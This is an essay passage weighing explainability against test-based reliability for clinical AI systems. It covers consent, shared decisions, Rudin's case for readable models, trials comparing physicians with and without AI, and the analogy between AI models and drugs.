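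In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with a measure of the system's uncertainty. They also expect doctors to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the quality of the input data. This is only a partial answer. An uncertainty measure based on old patients could easily miss the closure of the factory. Regular retesting could reveal it, but then a system would count as well tested only if it had been tested recently. And a doctor who must judge whether an output is reasonable needs some of the understanding that the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

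### What doctors owe their patients

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, think a doctor can't meet all her duties by relying on testing alone. Before an MRI scan, she can tell the patient roughly how it works and what the risks are, but she can't do the same for an opaque program. She also can't take proper responsibility for a recommendation whose basis she can't examine. And if she disagrees with the program, she needs to see which factors led to its result to judge whether they make medical sense.

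Amann and colleagues also answer the aspirin argument. They argue that doctors should still ask for an explanation when one is available, even though they rely on some treatments that nobody can explain. In their view, good performance alone is enough only when no explanation is possible.

For consent, Amann and colleagues require only that the doctor be able to say what the system takes in, what it puts out, and how it learned from examples. A hospital can provide that without knowing anything about the model's weights. Settling disagreements requires much more, because the explanation must be accurate and doctors must interpret it correctly. In the pneumonia experiment with biased models, even heat maps that revealed the bias helped clinicians very little. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors such as bias, and much less with random ones.

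Holm defends imperfect explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law. The law falsely treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. A simplified account of an AI model might be useful in the same way. But physicists know when the gas law fails and by how much, while a list of SHAP scores doesn't include that information. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach this standard. The dispute continues, and Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) have since revisited the critics' arguments in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

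Holm's argument from shared decisions is stronger. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She asks why this is better than a smaller operation, and the doctor can only say that the system has done well in tests. The woman can't weigh that answer against what matters to her. Holm limits his claim to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and accepts that test results may be enough for some other decisions.

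Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. If a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the program and say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor has to explain the options and their consequences, but doesn't have to explain the algorithm.

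That seems right for the woman with breast cancer. Survival rates and side effects for both operations would help her more than a list of feature scores. She would also need to know what the system was built to maximise. If it ranks treatments by survival and she cares most about avoiding suffering, its first choice may be wrong for her even if every prediction is correct.

### Rudin's answer, and the asthma patients again

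Cynthia Rudin would avoid the dispute over explanations by allowing only readable models in high-stakes decisions. The usual example in her favour is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Defenders of testing can answer that the model was accurate for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home without testing that use first. A trial would have exposed the problem even if no one could read the model.

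But in such a trial, some asthmatic patients would have gone home without the care they needed, while reading the rule harmed nobody. Researchers also have to suspect a problem before they can design a test for it. Readability is therefore most valuable before the system is used on any patients. Readability can also mislead, because a doctor who sees that some factor lowers the predicted risk may think it causes better health and try to act on it.

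Rudin's answer is harder to apply to raw signals. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery. It analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, using variables selected from millions of candidates, and has no simple physiological explanation. Under Rudin's rule, hospitals would have to stop using it unless someone built a readable version. If that version were less accurate, it would miss some cases that the current index catches.

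### When the doctor's review adds errors

If a system is more accurate than the doctor who reviews it, her corrections can make the result worse. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three relevant randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did no better than GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using AI also did no better than the AI alone.

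The dermatology study of CORA makes it possible to count the errors that physicians caught and those they added. The published counts imply the following for its 736 answers:

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician, after seeing CORA's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA alone | 644 (87.5%) |

The physicians' review corrected 31 of CORA's errors and introduced 67 new ones. EchoNext's developers had a similar result with cardiologists reading ECGs.

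These numbers are the best argument for letting some systems work alone. In 2018, researchers published a pivotal trial of one such autonomous system, which detects diabetic eye disease in primary care offices. Abgrall and colleagues set out the case against requiring explanations. They say it could be ethical to use an unexplained system that consistently outperforms clinicians, but they still want a clinician to verify its decisions.

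Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, but they rarely are. If the 31 errors that the physicians caught would have done more than 2.2 times as much harm on average as the 67 they introduced, their review still prevented more harm than it caused. The test questions also came with the facts already collected, whereas on a ward somebody has to notice when the record lists an operation that never took place. If no doctor looks at the outputs, the hospital also has no record of overrides, which could reveal a fault in the system.

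A hospital can also limit review to the cases where it helps. In the study of lung failure on X-rays, accuracy was slightly higher when physicians took over the fifth of the images for which the AI's result was uncertain, though the difference could be chance. Physicians still check some X-rays under this arrangement, but the AI handles the other four fifths alone, which partly supports the argument for removing doctors from some tasks.

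Bokov and colleagues also cite 2026 reviews in which doctors with an LLM did better on average than doctors without one, although the results varied widely and publication bias may have inflated them. These results are a reason to give doctors an LLM, but they don't show whether a doctor's review improves on the LLM's own answer.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A vendor can prevent this by freezing the model, but the model may still fail when the conditions in which it is used change. Drugs can fail for the same reason. Penicillin has not changed, yet many bacteria now resist it, so laboratories test which antibiotics still work. Hospitals similarly need to test their AI systems regularly.

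**Known ways to fail.** Laboratory tests are the better comparison here. Amann and colleagues note that doctors know which chemical reactions produce a result, although they can't explain any single result. This general knowledge helps laboratory staff recognize suspect results. For example, red blood cells release potassium when they burst, so staff request a new sample if damaged cells have made the potassium reading too high.

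Amann and colleagues suggest that a ranking of a model's most important inputs provides similar knowledge, but it provides less, because it can show that potassium matters to the model without showing when the model's use of it will go wrong. Researchers had no theory of neural networks from which to predict that a pneumonia detector would learn to recognise the hospital, so they had to find out by testing it on other hospitals' X-rays.

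A new drug normally has to be shown to work in trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, many despite a convincing theory and good early results. Most AI devices, by contrast, have reached the American market on evidence from past records at a single site. Anyone who defends an opaque system by comparing it to aspirin should therefore ask for randomised trials like those for drugs, which few systems have had. Such a trial would compare patients whose doctors have the system with patients whose doctors don't. It would measure the effects of ignored alerts and unnecessary treatment, which an accuracy figure leaves out.

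A software vendor can change a model overnight, whereas a drug company can't change a molecule and keep the old trial result. If a trial takes two years and the vendor releases an update every six months, the tested version will be several updates old by the time doctors read the results.

Software updates are easier to compare than drugs, though. A hospital can run the old and new versions of a program on the same 10,000 stored cases, whereas nobody can treat the same heart attack with both the old and the new drug. If the two versions disagree on 60 cases, experts only have to study those 60 to see whether the update made the diagnoses better or worse. This comparison misses errors that both versions share, and it doesn't show how doctors will react to the new version. For example, changing the colour of an alert could alter doctors' decisions even if the program's scores stay the same.

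### Doctors as black boxes

Abgrall and colleagues, several of whom work in intensive care, say that clinicians' own decisions are often as hard to explain as an AI's. Whether a patient gets a bed in intensive care can depend on intuition or on a bias the doctor isn't aware of. Doctors also use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. They argue that requiring more of an AI than of a doctor would be a double standard.

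Some clinicians seem comfortable relying on AI without fully understanding it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus group studies. In one, doctors and nurses at an American hospital were willing to trust a sepsis system they didn't fully understand. In another, people working on rare genetic diseases based their trust in AI on its reliability, its competence and the "intentions" behind it. But in a survey cited by Abgrall and colleagues, 71% of intensive care staff doubted or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions.

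The comparison with doctors weakens the demand for explanations, because a doctor may also come up with her reasons after making the diagnosis. However, a colleague can question her, and she can change her mind when she hears a new fact. Her mistakes also affect mainly her own patients, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. But few doctors have had their sensitivity and specificity measured for the diseases they diagnose. If opaque judgement is acceptable only when someone has tested it, hospitals should test their doctors' diagnoses more often too.

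### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on whether average reliability can justify a decision about one patient. If tests show that a system is right for 95% of patients, then 95% is the doctor's best estimate of the chance that it is right about her patient, unless she knows something that sets that patient apart. If the patient has lung disease, for example, and the system is right for only 70% of such patients, she should use 70%. A large enough audit can show how much accuracy varies between recognisable groups. An explanation of the diagnosis would also rely on averages, because "a high lactate makes sepsis more likely" is a generalisation from other patients.

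Whether past tests cover future conditions is also an empirical question, but it can be answered only after those conditions arrive. Hospitals could record how many systems that passed an audit fail within a year or after an update. A low failure rate would strengthen the case for relying on tests, but it would be weak evidence about how a system will handle an event with no precedent in the data. Some understanding of the model can help with such events. Anyone who knew that a model used priests' visits to predict death could have foreseen that it would have trouble when a pandemic stopped the visits, even before it made a wrong prediction.

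Researchers can also measure whether doctors' checks catch more errors than they create, but they have to do this separately for each task and repeat it as the systems improve. The best evidence would come from trials that compare doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone, and that track patients' outcomes. The trials with written cases leave out the examination, the follow-up tests and the patient's corrections, where doctors probably add the most.

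Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Researchers can count missed cancers and needless operations in a trial, but people have to decide how many needless operations are acceptable to find one more cancer. They also have to decide whether a patient is entitled to reasons, or to a human doctor, when neither would improve her chances. Amann and colleagues would say that she is entitled to reasons whenever someone can provide them. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet provide them reliably for a single patient. That is an empirical claim, and better methods could change the answer.
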